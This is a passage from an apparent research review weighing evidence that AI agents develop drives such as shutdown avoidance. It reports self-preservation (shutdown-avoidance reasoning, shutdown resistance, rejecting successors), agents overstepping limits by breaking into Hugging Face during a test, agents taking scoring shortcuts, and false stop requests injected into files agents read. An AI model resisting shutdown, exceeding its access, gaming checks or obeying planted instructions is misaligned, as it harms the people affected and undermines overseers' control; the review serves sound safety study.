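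In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model through successive stages of training. At each stage they gave it the same 76 prompts and had another model judge whether its answers contained reasoning such as a plan to avoid shutdown. Such reasoning appeared in 25.0% of answers after the model had learned from example answers, and in 38.2% after it had learned from people's preferences between answers. The model then trained on problems with checkable solutions, earning reward only for correct answers. During this stage the share peaked at 46.1% and ended at 11.8%.

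If stronger optimization toward a goal reliably produced drives, the share should have kept rising. But solving math problems gives a model no chance to benefit from avoiding shutdown, so there was no reason to expect a steady rise from what the reward favored. The peak is also uncertain, because two judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The low final figure is better supported, though only for this one model.

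### How researchers choose situations

Nobody can randomly sample situations for AI agents, just as biologists cannot randomly sample traits. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) describes its tests of summer 2026 as experiments in which researchers "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment". That is a sensible way to discover failures, but a model's failure rate in situations chosen for that purpose is weak evidence of its failure rate in ordinary use.

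Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered every aspect of what it claimed to measure, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. No study rated well on whether its result would hold in real use. The sample probably leans toward positive findings, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence and striking results attract more attention than null ones, yet it still supported only a weak judgment. The review does not cover newer models such as those in *Instrumental Choices* and *ShutdownMod*.

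Field observations avoid artificial scenarios but have no controls. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked. That reading fits pursuing a task better than a drive to survive, but a single incident with no comparison cannot show how much usefulness mattered.

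### Some role, important or sufficient

On Orzack and Sober's scale, one can claim that usefulness played some role in these behaviors (U), was an important cause of them (I), or is enough to explain them on its own (O).

For shortcuts, U is well supported, because models almost stopped using a permitted shortcut when it no longer helped. Usefulness also predicted whether shortcut use would rise or fall, both when the shortcut became useless and when the official route closed. That is enough to support I under Orzack and Sober's rule, though mostly for the few models that produced most of the cases. Under Potochnik's stricter reading, the evidence would support only U.

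Usefulness alone doesn't explain the results. If it did, agents would have taken the shortcut whenever it was the only way to finish, but they took it less than a fifth of the time. Individual AI models ranged from never taking it to taking it in one run out of six. Rules also affected the agents' behavior, so any adequate explanation has to include the rules.

The evidence on resistance to shutdown supports U but not yet I. Models complied most readily when their work had been cancelled, and both sides of the Palisade dispute accept that unfinished work matters. But no experiment has varied how useful it is to carry on while keeping the shutdown order identical, and unclear instructions and doubts about authority explain a good deal of the resistance. Models' rejection of better successors does not support even U, since a model should accept a useful successor.

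None of these grades applies to the drive claim as a whole, because nearly all of these experiments gave the models the same kind of goal, finishing an assigned job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make the same point about their own results. To test convergence, researchers would have to give agents very different goals and see whether they still came to seek the same means.

### Acting before the evidence is strong

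Waiting for the evidence that biologists would demand may be unwise, because wrongly assuming that an AI agent will let people switch it off might do great damage, while accepting a false explanation of a bird's crest does little.

Uuk and colleagues argue along these lines. People can improve weak evidence later, but they may not be able to reverse a loss of control. Published tests also lag behind the newest models. For the most dangerous behaviors, a fully realistic test might be too dangerous to run, in which case strong confirmation could not come before the harm.

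The argument depends on costs as well as probabilities. A precaution is worth taking if

p × e × L > c

where p is the probability that the harm will occur without the precaution, e is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of the precaution. If the loss would be 10,000 times the cost and the precaution would halve the risk, it is worth taking whenever p is above 0.02%. If the loss would be only 20 times the cost, p has to be above 10%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap precaution against a very large loss without justifying belief in the drive claim.

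This is a good reply to anyone who treats "not confirmed" as "safe". But if L is large enough, the inequality will seem to justify almost any precaution, however poor the evidence for p. Thorstad objects that some proposed ways of making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" because they make the agents worse at their work. Uuk and colleagues themselves recommend investing steadily in better tests, and advise against short-term alarm and against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

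Precautions can also create new dangers, because an outsider can easily disable an agent that stops for anyone. Biyani and colleagues placed false stop requests in files that agents read while working, and the agents had no way to check where the requests came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which ignored many genuine requests, stopped for none.

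The cause of a behavior also affects which precaution will work. Giving the two Gemini models an approved way to report an obstacle reduced their shortcuts, probably because they then had another acceptable way to end the task. The same option would do little to restrain an agent that had a drive to keep operating after its task was over.
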